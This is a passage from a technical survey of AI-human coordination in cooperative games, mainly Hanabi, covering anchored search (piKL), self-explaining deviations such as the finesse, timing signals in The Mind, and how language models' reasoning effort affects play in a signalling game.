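With mirror descent search, agents don't have to simulate each other, but they still need the same blueprint. A human partner has no blueprint that the agent could look up. At best, the agent can learn to imitate other people from records of their games. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* describes a network trained on about 236,000 two-player Hanabi games from the website Board Game Arena. In games outside the training data, its most probable move matched the human's move 63.6% of the time.

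### Why exact methods fail with people

Suppose Alice is an agent, Bob is a person, and she treats the network's top-ranked move as his blueprint. Each time he plays a different move, her exact belief rules out the hand she really holds. If the network predicts 63.6% of his moves correctly and its errors are independent, the chance that she still considers her real hand possible after five of his moves is only about 10%. She may eventually rule out every hand and have none left to search over.

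Alice can use the network's full probabilities instead of only its most probable move, but the network describes an average player, so a particular person may make a move to which the network gives almost no probability. Learned Belief Search handles such moves better because its belief network still produces plausible hands after them.

Alice's rollouts can also go wrong because they simulate Bob with the same imperfect network. The network's response to a hint that people never give is more or less arbitrary, since the training games contain no examples of it. If that response happens to help the team, the rollouts assign the hint a high value, and Alice may choose it even though it would confuse a real person.

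Hu and colleagues saw signs of this problem when they trained an agent to be the best possible partner for an imitation network. Two copies of the network averaged 19.72 points together, while the agent paired with the network averaged 23.19. They suspect that the agent had learned to exploit the network's flaws. The same agent averaged 21.21 with human experts.

### Staying close to an anchor policy

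The search method piKL limits this exploitation by penalising moves that people would be unlikely to make. It chooses action *a* with probability

P(*a*) = π_anchor(*a*) · exp(Q(*a*)/λ) / Σ π_anchor(*a′*) · exp(Q(*a′*)/λ)

Here π_anchor is the anchor policy, usually a network trained to imitate people, and Q(*a*) is the value that search estimates for action *a*. The formula has the same form as the mirror descent update, with λ in place of 1/η, so a larger λ keeps the agent closer to the anchor.

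Suppose that in two positions, the anchor gives the conventional move a probability of 0.9 and an unusual move 0.1. In the first position, the unusual move is worth 1 point more than the conventional one. In the second, the team has 18 points and one life left. The conventional move would lose that life and the whole score, so the unusual move is worth 18 points more.

| λ | Probability of the unusual move if it gains 1 point | Probability if it gains 18 points |
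|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.15 | over 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | over 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | over 0.99 |

At λ = 2, the agent usually keeps to the convention when little is at stake but almost always avoids the disaster. At λ = 0.2, it abandons the convention to gain a single point, which is risky if the estimate of that gain depends on a flawed model of the partner.

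In cooperative games, researchers often have the agent play its most probable action instead of sampling one. As in mirror descent search, the agent then switches from the anchor's most probable action only if another action offers a large enough gain. The required gain is λ times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two actions' anchor probabilities, or 2.2λ points in the example.

### Can search make play more human?

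Results from chess suggest that an anchor need not force a compromise between playing well and playing like a person, at least when it has the right strength. The piKL researchers used three Maia networks, each trained on roughly 10 million online games to imitate players in one rating range. They added a tree search with 50 simulated continuations per move and varied the weight the search gave to the network's move probabilities.

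| Network and players predicted | Without search | Best anchored search | Weakest anchor tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Maia1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Maia1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |

The figures are the share of human moves that each version predicted correctly, with standard errors of about 0.1 percentage points or less. For Maia1900, four of the five anchor strengths improved on the network alone, so the gain doesn't depend on a single setting. The gain also grew with the players' rating. The researchers attribute this to stronger players planning further ahead, so a model that never plans doesn't capture part of how they choose moves.

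Earlier work with Maia found that search made its predictions of human moves much worse. That work used the settings of a standard chess engine, which favor strength over staying close to human play. So whether search makes an agent less human-like depends on how the agent uses the results.

Chess has no hidden cards and no partner who has to interpret a move, so these results don't show that people would understand a teammate that uses search.

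### Anchored search in Hanabi

For Hanabi, the researchers combined piKL with SPARTA to make piKL-SPARTA. The imitation network served as both the blueprint and the anchor, and a learned belief network supplied the possible hands. The agent ran 10,000 rollouts per move and fell back on the blueprint if the belief network produced no hand consistent with the visible cards.

The next table shows how often the search predicted human moves and how well it played in self-play. In the self-play games, each player always took its most probable action.

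| λ | Human moves predicted | Average score, one searcher | Average score, two searchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no anchor) | 25.3% | 22.78 | 19.98 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.07 | 23.72 |
| 1 | 60.2% | 22.76 | 23.39 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 22.41 | 22.93 |
| 5 | 63.5% | 21.91 | 22.36 |
| 10 | 63.7% | 21.45 | 21.98 |
| Blueprint without search | 63.6% | 19.72 | 19.72 |

Without an anchor, search chose the human's move only a quarter of the time. With λ = 10, it predicted human moves as well as the blueprint did, and a single searcher still raised the score by 1.73 points. At that setting, a move with half the probability of the anchor's most likely move has to be worth 6.9 points more to match it. Search therefore mostly decides between moves that people choose about equally often, or avoids a large loss of points.

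The games fit this explanation. The researchers found that the imitation network had learned bad moves from its training data, and that piKL-SPARTA avoided many of them while keeping the same signaling conventions. It was especially good at preventing the loss of the third life.

### Why two anchored searchers can do well without a guarantee

Adding a second independent searcher lowered the average score by 2.80 points without an anchor but raised it by 0.65 with one (λ = 0.5). With the anchor, both players still wrongly assumed that their partner was following the blueprint, but the assumption did much less harm because neither player strayed far from the blueprint.

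With λ = 0.5, a move that is ten times less likely under the anchor than its most likely move must be worth 1.15 points more. The mirror descent program described earlier required about 0.12 points for the same move. Two piKL searchers therefore depart from the blueprint mainly to correct large mistakes. Otherwise, they send the signals that their partner's belief network learned to interpret.

The anchor also seems to help a single searcher keep its beliefs accurate. A single searcher scored 23.07 with λ = 0.5 and 22.78 without an anchor. The researchers suggest that search without an anchor leads to positions unlike those in the belief network's training games. A single searcher with exact beliefs and no anchor scored 23.49, which is consistent with this explanation.

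These players don't meet the conditions of the theorem for mirror descent search, so nothing guarantees that a given λ is safe. Two anchored searchers could still do badly if a rare misunderstanding is very damaging or if their estimates for unusual moves are far too high.

These scores also come from agents that share one anchor, which a human partner doesn't share. The imitation network incorrectly predicts more than a third of people's moves.

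### From imitating people to playing with them

Hu and colleagues built an agent called piKL3 for play with real people. They applied the anchor in three places:

1. **Modelling people of different skill.** The researchers generated 250,000 games between piKL searchers, each with a λ drawn from a range centred on 1, 2, 5 or 10. They then trained a network to imitate these games, with the level of λ as an input. All the searchers used the original human imitation network as their anchor. The new network averaged between 21.81 and 22.66 in self-play, depending on the level, compared with 19.72 for the original.
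2. **Training a partner for these models.** An agent learned by reinforcement learning to play well with the new network. During training, it chose the action with the highest value of Q + λ ln π_anchor, with λ = 0.1. A move that people make a tenth as often as another had to be worth 0.23 points more, enough to discourage odd moves with tiny benefits.
3. **Searching during play.** The finished agent ran piKL with 5,000 rollouts per move and λ = 2. Its anchor was now the policy from the second step, and it simulated its partner with an imitation of the games from the first.

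The search is meant to catch severe errors when a person's moves lead to a position unlike any in training. A neural network may choose almost any move there, but simulating a few moves often reveals that a choice would be disastrous. Because λ is high, the agent otherwise stays close to its trained policy. A move that is ten times less likely under this policy than the most likely move has to gain 4.6 points to be chosen.

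### Two studies with human players

In the first study, 56 testers of varying skill each played one game with a human expert, one with piKL3 and one with a baseline agent. The baseline, mentioned earlier, had learned to play well with the plain imitation network and did not search. The experts had all played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. Players couldn't chat and had random usernames, and both agents varied their response times so that they were harder to identify.

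| Testers, by their own rating | With a human expert | With the baseline | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

The difference of 0.45 points between the two agents' overall averages is not significant, since the averages have standard errors of 1.3 to 1.5 points. The two newcomers account for 0.36 points of the difference. Among beginners and intermediate players, the baseline did slightly better.

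Hu and colleagues conclude that piKL3 outperforms human experts as a partner for strangers. Its lead of 2.64 points is less than 1.5 standard errors if we treat the games as independent, although a paired comparison might be more precise because the same testers played with both piKL3 and the experts. The baseline also scored higher than the experts, so an agent may not need search to do well with this mix of players.

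The experts did far better with one another than with either agent. Hu and colleagues think this is because experts have converged on a few well-known sets of conventions that they easily recognise. Experts also mostly play on other websites, so the training data contained relatively few of their games.

In the second study, experts played up to 20 games each, alternating between the two agents and knowing which one they were playing with. They averaged 21.21 points over 111 games with the baseline and 22.23 points over 113 games with piKL3 (p = 0.097). They got a perfect score in 22.5% of games with the baseline and 31.9% with piKL3 (p = 0.058). Both differences favour piKL3, but neither is significant at the usual 0.05 level. The experts could learn each agent's habits over several games, so these results are weaker evidence about first meetings.

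No ablation isolates the effect of test-time search. The two agents differed in their model of people, their training and whether they searched. Hu and colleagues explain that they couldn't collect enough games to test these parts separately. Even if piKL3 is the better partner, its advantage could come entirely from training.

### When there is little human data

The Board Game Arena games are not public, so such results are hard to reproduce. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues therefore created artificial partners that other researchers can test their agents against online (*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, 2025). They trained the two-player versions to imitate the play in 101,096 games from hanab.live, then improved them through self-play with a penalty for deviating from the imitation policy.

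This training almost eliminated games in which the team lost all its lives. Partners trained by imitation alone had scored zero in 11% and 18% of games for the two versions, while the finished partners scored zero in at most 0.1%. Their accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 3 and 8 percentage points, to 63%. Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate test would be to have these partners play with real people, which they leave to future work.

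Entrants receive only 3,079 human games, 1,858 of them with two players. The first two-player results show how much an anchor depends on its data.

| Agent | Human information used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | None | 21.04 |
| Best response to imitated play | 1,858 games | 19.41 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 |
| Self-play anchored to imitated play | 1,858 games | 12.76 |
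| DeepSeek-R1 with conventions | Written conventions | 9.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 5.43 |
| Imitation alone | 1,858 games | 2.12 |

Off-Belief Learning starts with agents that read past actions almost literally, then trains further levels, each of which interprets actions as if the previous level had chosen them. It used no human games, yet did better than the agents that learned from a small number of them. A best response to a network trained on the full dataset averaged 22.59, so human data helped when there was enough of it. An agent anchored to a poor imitation may stay close to conventions that its partner doesn't use.

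DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning language model from early 2025, scored much higher with a description of the players' conventions than without one, but its median score was still zero because it typically lost all three lives. Dizdarević and colleagues tested it on only 100 games, compared with 1,000 for the other agents.

A written description of conventions can now serve as an anchor in place of a large set of games. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave language models tools for writing and running programs and a description of the basic conventions used on hanab.live. The models wrote programs to play Hanabi and revised them after testing them in self-play. These programs outperformed earlier zero-shot coordination methods when paired with a community-built bot that follows the same conventions. In self-play, and when paired with other programs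 written in the same way, they were weaker than the best existing agents.

Chirra and colleagues then trained a new agent in self-play and penalised it for deviating from the actions chosen by one of these programs. It achieved the highest scores so far with both the community bot and the artificial partners from the 2025 challenge. The written conventions specified which of many possible signalling systems the agent should learn, and training improved its play within that system. The result supports anchoring to conventions. But all the deliberation took place before the game, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the agent also searched during play.

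### Learning about the partner during play

A fixed anchor still describes people in general after the agent has watched one person make many moves. *Towards Foresighted AI Cooperators with LLM-driven Decision-Time Planning* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that uses its current partner's moves to predict what that partner will do. The paper tests the agent in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and have to prepare and deliver dishes without getting in each other's way.

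Their DTPAgent uses a small language model with no training for the game. Before each move, it does the following:

1. It gives the model examples of what the partner did in earlier situations and asks it to predict the partner's next action.
2. It uses a second copy of the model to predict how the kitchen will change and what reward the team will receive.
3. It simulates ten continuations for each of its own possible actions, choosing its later actions at random. It then takes the action that led to the highest total reward in any simulation.

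DTPAgent correctly predicted 50% to 62% of its partner's actions, depending on the kitchen, while random guesses were right 16% to 18% of the time. When Jing and colleagues replaced the partner model with random guesses, the team's reward fell considerably. When its partners were networks that imitate human players, DTPAgent generally did better than trained agents and other methods based on language models. Increasing the simulations per action from 1 to 20 generally raised the reward further.

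Extra computation can therefore improve coordination even when the partner model is wrong roughly 40 to 50% of the time. But wrong predictions do less harm in Overcooked than in Hanabi. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, so neither has to infer hidden facts from the other's actions, and a wrong prediction usually only wastes time.

DTPAgent's search would also be dangerous in Hanabi because it values an action by its best rollout, whereas SPARTA averages over its rollouts. If a card is playable with probability 0.3, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten simulations will show a successful play, making the action look safe. More simulations would make this worse. DTPAgent also has no anchor to keep it from choosing actions that people would find strange, and Jing and colleagues did not test it with people.

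### How people respond to partners they can't read

People tend to read intentions into a partner's hints even when there are none. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) analysed 2,040 recorded Hanabi games in which people played with one of three rule-based agents. Two of the agents chose hints by reasoning about what the person would do with them. The third, Outer, simply gave informative hints.

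People took about the same risk with all three agents, playing cards that had a 38% to 41% chance of failing based on the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. But 34.4% of plays actually failed with Outer, compared with 14.4% with the better of the other two. The difference also appeared when Fukushima and colleagues compared the same people's games with different partners. Players apparently trusted Outer's hints to mean more than they did, and lost lives as a result. Two participants made more than half of the plays, so the exact percentages may not hold for other groups.

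A partner can also be hard to understand without lowering the score. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play three games with SmartBot and three with an agent trained by Other-Play. They didn't know which agent was which. Their scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but they clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, found it easier to understand and felt it understood them better.

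Experienced players rated the Other-Play agent much lower than novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is hard when a partner's moves don't follow a familiar pattern. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with the Other-Play agent, and all three reported the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with the Other-Play agent and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot.

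Neither agent searched during play, so the study doesn't show how people would judge a searching partner. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), a more recent study, used Hanabi games between 94 participants and human, rule-based and trained partners to develop questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems. These questionnaires could help researchers find out how people judge partners that search.

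A partner's frustration can also undermine the agent's search. After the Other-Play agent ignored several hints, one participant in the study by Siu and colleagues said, "At this point, I don't know what the point is." The researchers report that some players stopped trying to work with the agent. Someone who has given up no longer plays like the people in the training games, so an agent that still simulates a cooperative partner will misjudge the value of its next move.

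## Can a partner work out why an agent deviated?

Some deviations work because they make no sense under the usual rules. In a real call to 911, the American emergency number, the caller asked to order a pizza. The dispatcher said this was the wrong number, but the caller insisted that the dispatcher didn't understand and kept ordering. The dispatcher then realised that the caller was reporting domestic violence and asked whether "the other guy" was still there. The caller said yes and asked for a large pizza. The dispatcher sent help, with instructions to turn the sirens off before arriving.

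Hu, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination*, use this call as their opening example. A self-explaining deviation is an action that looks like a mistake under the usual policy, so that a partner who trusts the agent's competence infers a hidden reason and responds to it. Formally, it is a pair of actions, Alice's deviation *a*₁ and Bob's response *a*₂, that meets three conditions:

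- Given what Alice can see, the pair gives the team at least the expected score of the blueprint.
- From what both players know, the blueprint would almost never produce *a*₁.
- Bob can work out *a*₂ from common knowledge and *a*₁ alone.

Bob may have no way to check the first condition himself. He has to trust that Alice did.

### The trampoline-tiger game

Alice stands on a balcony, and Bob stands below next to a lever. The lever either puts a trampoline under the balcony or releases a tiger. Alice can see which, and she decides whether to jump. Bob sees only whether she jumped, and then decides whether to pull the lever.

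| Alice | Behind the lever | Bob pulls | Bob doesn't pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | Trampoline | 1 | −10 |
| Jumps | Tiger | −20 | −10 |
| Stays | Trampoline | 0 | 0 |
| Stays | Tiger | −10 | 0 |

In the original game, a safe landing is worth 1 point, doing nothing is worth 0, and the trampoline is there with probability 0.1. The 10-point penalty per death is illustrative.

Suppose neither player ever does anything under the blueprint. Neither can gain by changing alone, because Alice would fall if she jumped and Bob would probably release the tiger if he pulled. A single searcher would therefore leave the team's score at 0, just as it left the score at 8 in the reduced Hanabi game.

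Bob can still work out why Alice jumped. If there is a tiger, jumping kills her whatever he does, so a competent Alice would jump only if there were a trampoline. Bob should therefore pull when she jumps. Alice can anticipate this reasoning, so she jumps whenever she sees a trampoline, and the team averages 0.1.

### How IMPROVISED chooses and decodes a deviation

Hu and colleagues turned this reasoning into a search algorithm called IMPROVISED. On Alice's turn, it works as follows:

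1. It finds the actions that the blueprint would never take, whatever Alice might be seeing. In the toy game, the only one is jumping.
2. It scores each pair of such an action and a possible response.
3. It predicts Bob's response to each *a*₁, giving *a*₂ a probability proportional to exp(Score/*t*). With a small *t*, Bob almost always picks the response with the highest score.
4. Using what she actually sees, Alice estimates the value of each deviation against these predicted responses. In the Hanabi experiments, she deviates only if the best one gains at least 0.05 points. Otherwise she plays the blueprint.

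The score in the second step is

Score(*a*₁, *a*₂) = Σ *b*(*s*) · max[Q(*s*, *a*₁, *a*₂), Q(*s*)]

Here *b*(*s*) is the probability, given common knowledge, that Alice sees *s*. Q(*s*, *a*₁, *a*₂) is the team's expected score if the players play *a*₁ and *a*₂ and then return to the blueprint, and Q(*s*) is the expected score if they follow the blueprint throughout.

To decode Alice's move, Bob checks whether the blueprint could have produced it. If so, he plays the blueprint too. If not, he repeats the first three steps and plays the response with the highest score.

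Bob's trust in Alice enters the formula through the maximum. A jump followed by a pull scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, because Alice would have stayed put if she had seen a tiger. A jump without a pull scores 0, so Bob pulls. If he averaged over everything Alice might have seen, pulling would be worth −17.9 and leaving the lever alone −10, so he would let her fall.

Because Alice deviates only with actions the blueprint never uses, she doesn't change what its ordinary signals mean.

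Hu and colleagues also tested a version that ranks responses by how likely they are to improve on the blueprint, rather than by their average score. They thought this might be closer to how people reason.

Both versions found the best policy in every run of the toy game. Of two widely used methods for training teams of agents, MAPPO found it in 2 of 20 runs and QMIX in none of 24. Agents in every run quickly learned to avoid the large penalties. A likely reason for the failures is that partners act almost at random early in training, so agents stop jumping before a jump can come to mean anything. Language models can reason about both players' moves from a description of the game, and Hayler and colleagues found that programs written by several such models solved it.

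### Finesse plays in Hanabi

Hanabi players have a self-explaining deviation called the finesse, which needs at least three players. Suppose the red pile is empty, Bob has just drawn the red 1, and Carol, who moves after him, holds a red 2. Alice gives Carol a hint that by convention means "play this card", although the play would fail if Carol made it now. Bob can see Carol's card and knows that Alice can see it too. The hint makes sense only if his new card is the red 1, so he plays it, though no one has told him anything about it. Carol then only has to follow the usual convention and play her 2, so two points come from a single hint.

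The idea seems to come easily to people. Chen (2023) recalls in *the depth of hanabi* that a casual group with little strategy already had some form of it.

Trained agents are much worse at working out why a partner deviated. Hu and colleagues collected positions suitable for a finesse from 1,000 games with each of four blueprints. They forced Alice and Bob to make the right moves and checked whether Carol then played her card. A network that imitates people played it in 86% of cases. SAD, Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning, all trained without human games, played it in 32% to 43%. The finesse therefore depends on an existing convention, because Carol has to read the hint as an instruction to play.

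Even the imitation network, on its own, made a finesse in only one of the 1,183 positions where Carol would have completed it. Hu and colleagues used this network as the blueprint and ran the search methods on 1,000 of these positions.

| Method | Finesses in 1,000 positions |
|---|---|
| Blueprint | 0 |
| SPARTA | 52 |
| IMPROVISED, ranking by average score | 264 |
| IMPROVISED, ranking by chance of improvement | 269 |

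SPARTA could choose from the same moves, so the difference comes from searching over pairs. The players computed their predictions separately and without a shared random seed, so Bob actually had to decode Alice's move. In the other positions, IMPROVISED may have found a better deviation or none worth making. Using IMPROVISED only in these positions raised the average score from 17.18 to about 18.1.

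In 100 full games, the version that ranks by average score made 29 finesses, compared with 3 for SPARTA, and raised the blueprint's average from 17.80 to 23.54. Even at two points each, the finesses would account for only about 0.6 points per game of that gain. The spread of the blueprint's scores suggests that it scored zero in nearly a fifth of its games. With search, zeros must have been very rare. Most of the gain probably comes from preventing these losses through other kinds of deviation, which Hu and colleagues warn may be hard for people to interpret.

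### When the inference fails

Bob has to notice that Alice has deviated before he can work out why. In the earlier worked example, her hints at dead cards misled him because they looked like normal hints. He can recognise a finesse only because he sees Carol's card.

One response to the deviation also has to stand out. In their preprint, Hu and colleagues describe it as the unique unconventional action that could lead to a better result. Suppose Alice can deviate in two ways, *x* and *w*. The best response to *x* could be *y* or *z*, depending on what she sees, while the best response to *w* is always *z*. If all three pairs of deviation and response have the same score, her partner Bob can only guess how to respond to *x*. IMPROVISED takes this into account when it predicts his response, so it favours *w* when Alice needs *z*.

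Close scores can cause the same trouble. In the trampoline game with the payoffs above, Alice has to be more than 91% sure that Bob will pull, because the penalty for a fall is ten times the reward for a safe landing. The two responses score 0.1 and 0, so the formula predicts a pull with that much confidence only if *t* is below about 0.04.

Human players reduce the ambiguity by ranking the possible explanations in advance. According to a class handout from MIT ESP (2023), a student-run teaching programme, a player in Bob's position should first look for a card already known to be the missing one, then for a hinted card that could be it. He should play an unhinted card only if he has neither. Among people who have learned such rules, a finesse is itself partly a convention. The handout also describes the "bluff", which exploits the finesse. Bob's explanation can be wrong and the bluff still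 works, because he only needs to play a playable card and doesn't have to know which pile it belongs on.

Both players also have to reason to the same depth. If Alice jumps and Bob only follows the blueprint, she falls. The opposite mismatch occurs if Alice uses ordinary search and gives a hint about Carol's card for some unrelated reason, but Bob looks for a hidden message. He may then play his newest card blindly and lose a life. Alice's extra deliberation therefore makes a move self-explaining only if Bob would reach the same conclusion about it. IMPROVISED assumes that the partners' policies are known exactly and that the partners run IMPROVISED too. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions are unrealistic with partners from elsewhere.

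#### What happens if Bob expects mistakes

Under the noise model described earlier, a jump is a random slip, equally likely whether there is a tiger or a trampoline, so Bob learns nothing from it. He still gives the trampoline a probability of 0.1 and leaves the lever alone.

Bob could allow for both possibilities. Suppose he gives probability *c* to Alice being a player who jumps exactly when there is a trampoline. Otherwise, he assumes that she follows the blueprint but jumps by accident with probability ε, whatever is behind the lever. With the payoffs above, he should pull if the trampoline's probability is above 10/21, which means that

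*c* / (1 − *c*) > 7.2ε

If accidental jumps happen 1% of the time, Bob needs to believe there is only about a 7% chance that Alice is a deliberate jumper. If they happen 10% of the time, he needs to believe the chance is 42%. Alice needs to be much surer of Bob than he is of her, so in a team that makes frequent mistakes, she may never try a deliberate jump.

The 911 caller had an advantage over Alice, who can jump only once. The dispatcher took the caller's first request for a mistake, but the caller could repeat it until that explanation became implausible.

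### When partners read meaning into a delay

A partner may also interpret how long an agent takes to act. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (Yang, Gudavalli and Hu, November 2026) studied this using a simplified two-player version of the card game The Mind. Each player holds cards numbered between 1 and 100 and can't see the other's. Together they must play all the cards in ascending order, without turns or communication. The only clue to a partner's lowest card is how long the partner waits.

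The researchers tested 150 people, ten language models and three computer-use agents, which operate the game through its screen. All of them played with simple programs. Some of these programs waited in proportion to the gap between the last card played and their own lowest card. Others treated silence as evidence. They assumed that a partner whose lowest card is *k* would still be silent after *t* seconds with probability

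exp(−(*t* / (τ(*k* − *c*)))²)

where *c* is the last card played and τ is the tempo in seconds per unit of card value, initially 0.5. They played once they were 85% sure of holding the lower card.

Suppose the last card was a 10 and the partner has been silent for ten seconds. The silence has a probability of about 0.85 if the partner's lowest card is a 60, but only 0.02 if it is a 20, so it favours the 60 by a factor of about 47.

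People, language models and computer-use agents generally did best with partners that reasoned this way. This reasoning also best described how most of the larger models behaved, and how people behaved with the more sophisticated partners. With the simplest partners, a fixed waiting time described people's behavior better.

People also adapted during the game. Between the first and last third of their cards, their error rates fell from 18.8% to 12.6% with one kind of partner that adjusted its tempo, and from 14.6% to 10.7% with another. With the same two kinds of partner, GPT-6 Astra's error rates went from 9.5% to 9.4% and from 10.0% to 7.2%. Yang and colleagues see the model's adaptation as limited, but it had less room to improve because it started with fewer errors than people finished with.

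The language models played on a simulated clock. In the main version, they chose once per simulated second whether to wait or play, and the time they spent reasoning didn't count. When the researchers changed the length of these steps, the models' waiting times often changed too, as if they were partly counting prompts instead of seconds. The computer-use agents played in real time and matched people's success rates, but took much longer. Yang and colleagues doubt that slow reasoning alone explains the extra time, because with some partners these agents hesitated about as long as people did.

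The study did not vary how long an agent deliberates, so any effect of deliberation on the signal is an inference from its model. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the partner is still computing after ten seconds, whatever card it holds. The same silence is then only about 4 times as likely with the 60 as with the 20, because slow computation could explain it in either case. If the chance is 50%, the silence is less than twice as likely with the 60.

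A single long computation could also affect later moves. The programs that adjust their tempo give the latest observation a weight of 0.3. If an agent would normally wait 5 seconds before playing a card 10 higher than the last, but computes for another 10 seconds, its partner raises its estimate of the tempo from 0.5 to 0.8 seconds per unit. The partner will then interpret the agent's next wait on the wrong scale.

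An agent could hide how long it spent thinking by acting at the moment its partner would expect, provided it finishes computing by then. It could also wait a fixed time before every move. A fixed delay would do little harm in Hanabi, where players communicate through hints, but in The Mind it would remove timing, the only signal the players have.

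## Do language models coordinate worse when they reason longer?

The effect of longer reasoning depends on the model and the task. In a small signalling game, more reasoning lowered one small model's score but made two of three newer models choose the safe action more often. It made no clear difference when models had to settle on one of several equally good answers, and it helped teams carry out long plans in a survival game. Several of these experiments varied the amount of deliberation directly, using either the model's reasoning effort setting or the prompt.

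### A free signal or a safe reveal

Hayler and colleagues tested reasoning effort in Cat and Dog, the game in which Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 gave opposite meanings to a light. Two players, Alice and Bob, share all rewards and are separated by a wall. Alice has either a cat or a dog on her side, and Bob tries to name it. Alice can turn on a light that Bob sees or leave it off, and neither choice loses points. She can also remove the wall and lose 5 points, or end the game and gain 1 point. If the game continues, Bob either names an animal or ends the game and gains half a point.

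| Alice | Bob | Points for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the game | – | 1 |
| Removes the wall | Names the animal he sees | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Signals with the light | Guesses right | 10 |
| Signals with the light | Guesses wrong | −10 |
| Signals with the light | Bails out | 0.5 |

With an agreed code, the pair would earn 10 points every time. Without one, suppose Alice thinks Bob will guess and will read the light her way with probability *p*. Signalling then earns 20*p* − 10 on average, which beats the safe 5 only if *p* is above 0.75. Nothing in the game favours "on means cat" over "on means dog", so between strangers *p* is 0.5. Signalling then earns 0 on average, so Alice should remove the wall.

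Two small models did this less reliably than they should have at every effort setting. The table gives their average scores over 100 games per setting.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.23 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.20 | −0.75 | 0.41 |

All six averages are below the 5 points that Alice could have secured alone. GPT-5 mini's average fell by 2.4 points from low to high effort, a little over two standard errors. Grok's standard errors are about 1 point, so the differences between its averages could easily be due to chance. Hayler and colleagues describe effort and score as negatively correlated in both models, but only the GPT-5 mini result provides much evidence for this.

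They label these scores cross-play, but Grok's medium-effort score is identical to the one they report elsewhere for Grok playing with itself, so the partners were probably copies of the same model. If so, the models failed even with partners that had the same training and the same prompt except for the role.

### How a model talks itself into a convention

Hayler and colleagues examined the failures and found that, at higher effort, the small models more often invented a shared convention and assumed their partner would use it too. Their published example of this comes from the larger Gemini 3 Pro. Playing Alice, it wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer one meaning of the light and that removing the wall was very safe. It then reasoned that "a potential 10 is much better" and looked for a meaning that seemed usual. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, never considered bailing out.

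A model can recognise the ambiguity and still signal. To reach the safe choice, it also has to conclude that its partner faces the same ambiguity, and then accept a guaranteed loss of 5 points. Hayler and colleagues observed a strong aversion to that loss. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to notice the problem, but also to justify the option it favours.

Several models didn't even have a consistent code of their own. When the researchers prompted each model 100 times from the same position, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on whether they were shown a cat or a dog, so the light carried no information about the animal. This is probably because the model is shown only one animal at a time. When shown a cat, it treats "on" as the natural signal for cat, and it does the same for a dog, without checking what it would have done in the other case.

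If each model consistently treated the same code as natural, it should do well when told that its partner is a copy. When the researchers added this information to the prompt, GPT-5.2 did worse. It removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned the light on for both animals.

Reasoning still helped in some cases. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always chose to remove the wall under the standard prompt. When the researchers switched off the models' reasoning and read the choice from the probabilities of the possible answers, both made much worse choices. When the prompt warned against arbitrary conventions, GPT-5 mini's average rose slightly with reasoning effort, from 4.47 to 4.92.

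### Newer models and the safe choice

Hayler and colleagues also measured how often three newer models, playing Alice, removed the wall.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

The standard errors are 2 to 4 percentage points, so the increases for Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 are clear, but the increase for GPT-5.6 Sol could be due to chance. In every other case, these models signalled with the light. If every signal led to a coin flip, Claude Opus 5 would average 0 points at low effort and 3.7 at high effort.

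These results don't establish that extra reasoning hurts weak models and helps strong ones. The small models' results are team scores, which also depend on what Bob does, whereas the newer models were tested only on Alice's choice. Capability doesn't predict that choice well either. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with about a trillion parameters, did worse than Qwen3-14B.

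A model can also be right to make few safe choices. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for cat and coordinated well with itself, so it would have lost points by removing the wall in those games. The same habit failed when it played with other models.

The same models do much better when they get feedback. In a ten-round version, where the players can earn up to 100 points and the safe choice guarantees 50, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 with itself and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. Players in a single round have no chance to correct an imagined convention, but over ten rounds a pair that misreads the first signal can learn from the result and still earn 80 points by getting the other nine right.

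### When the payoffs single out an answer

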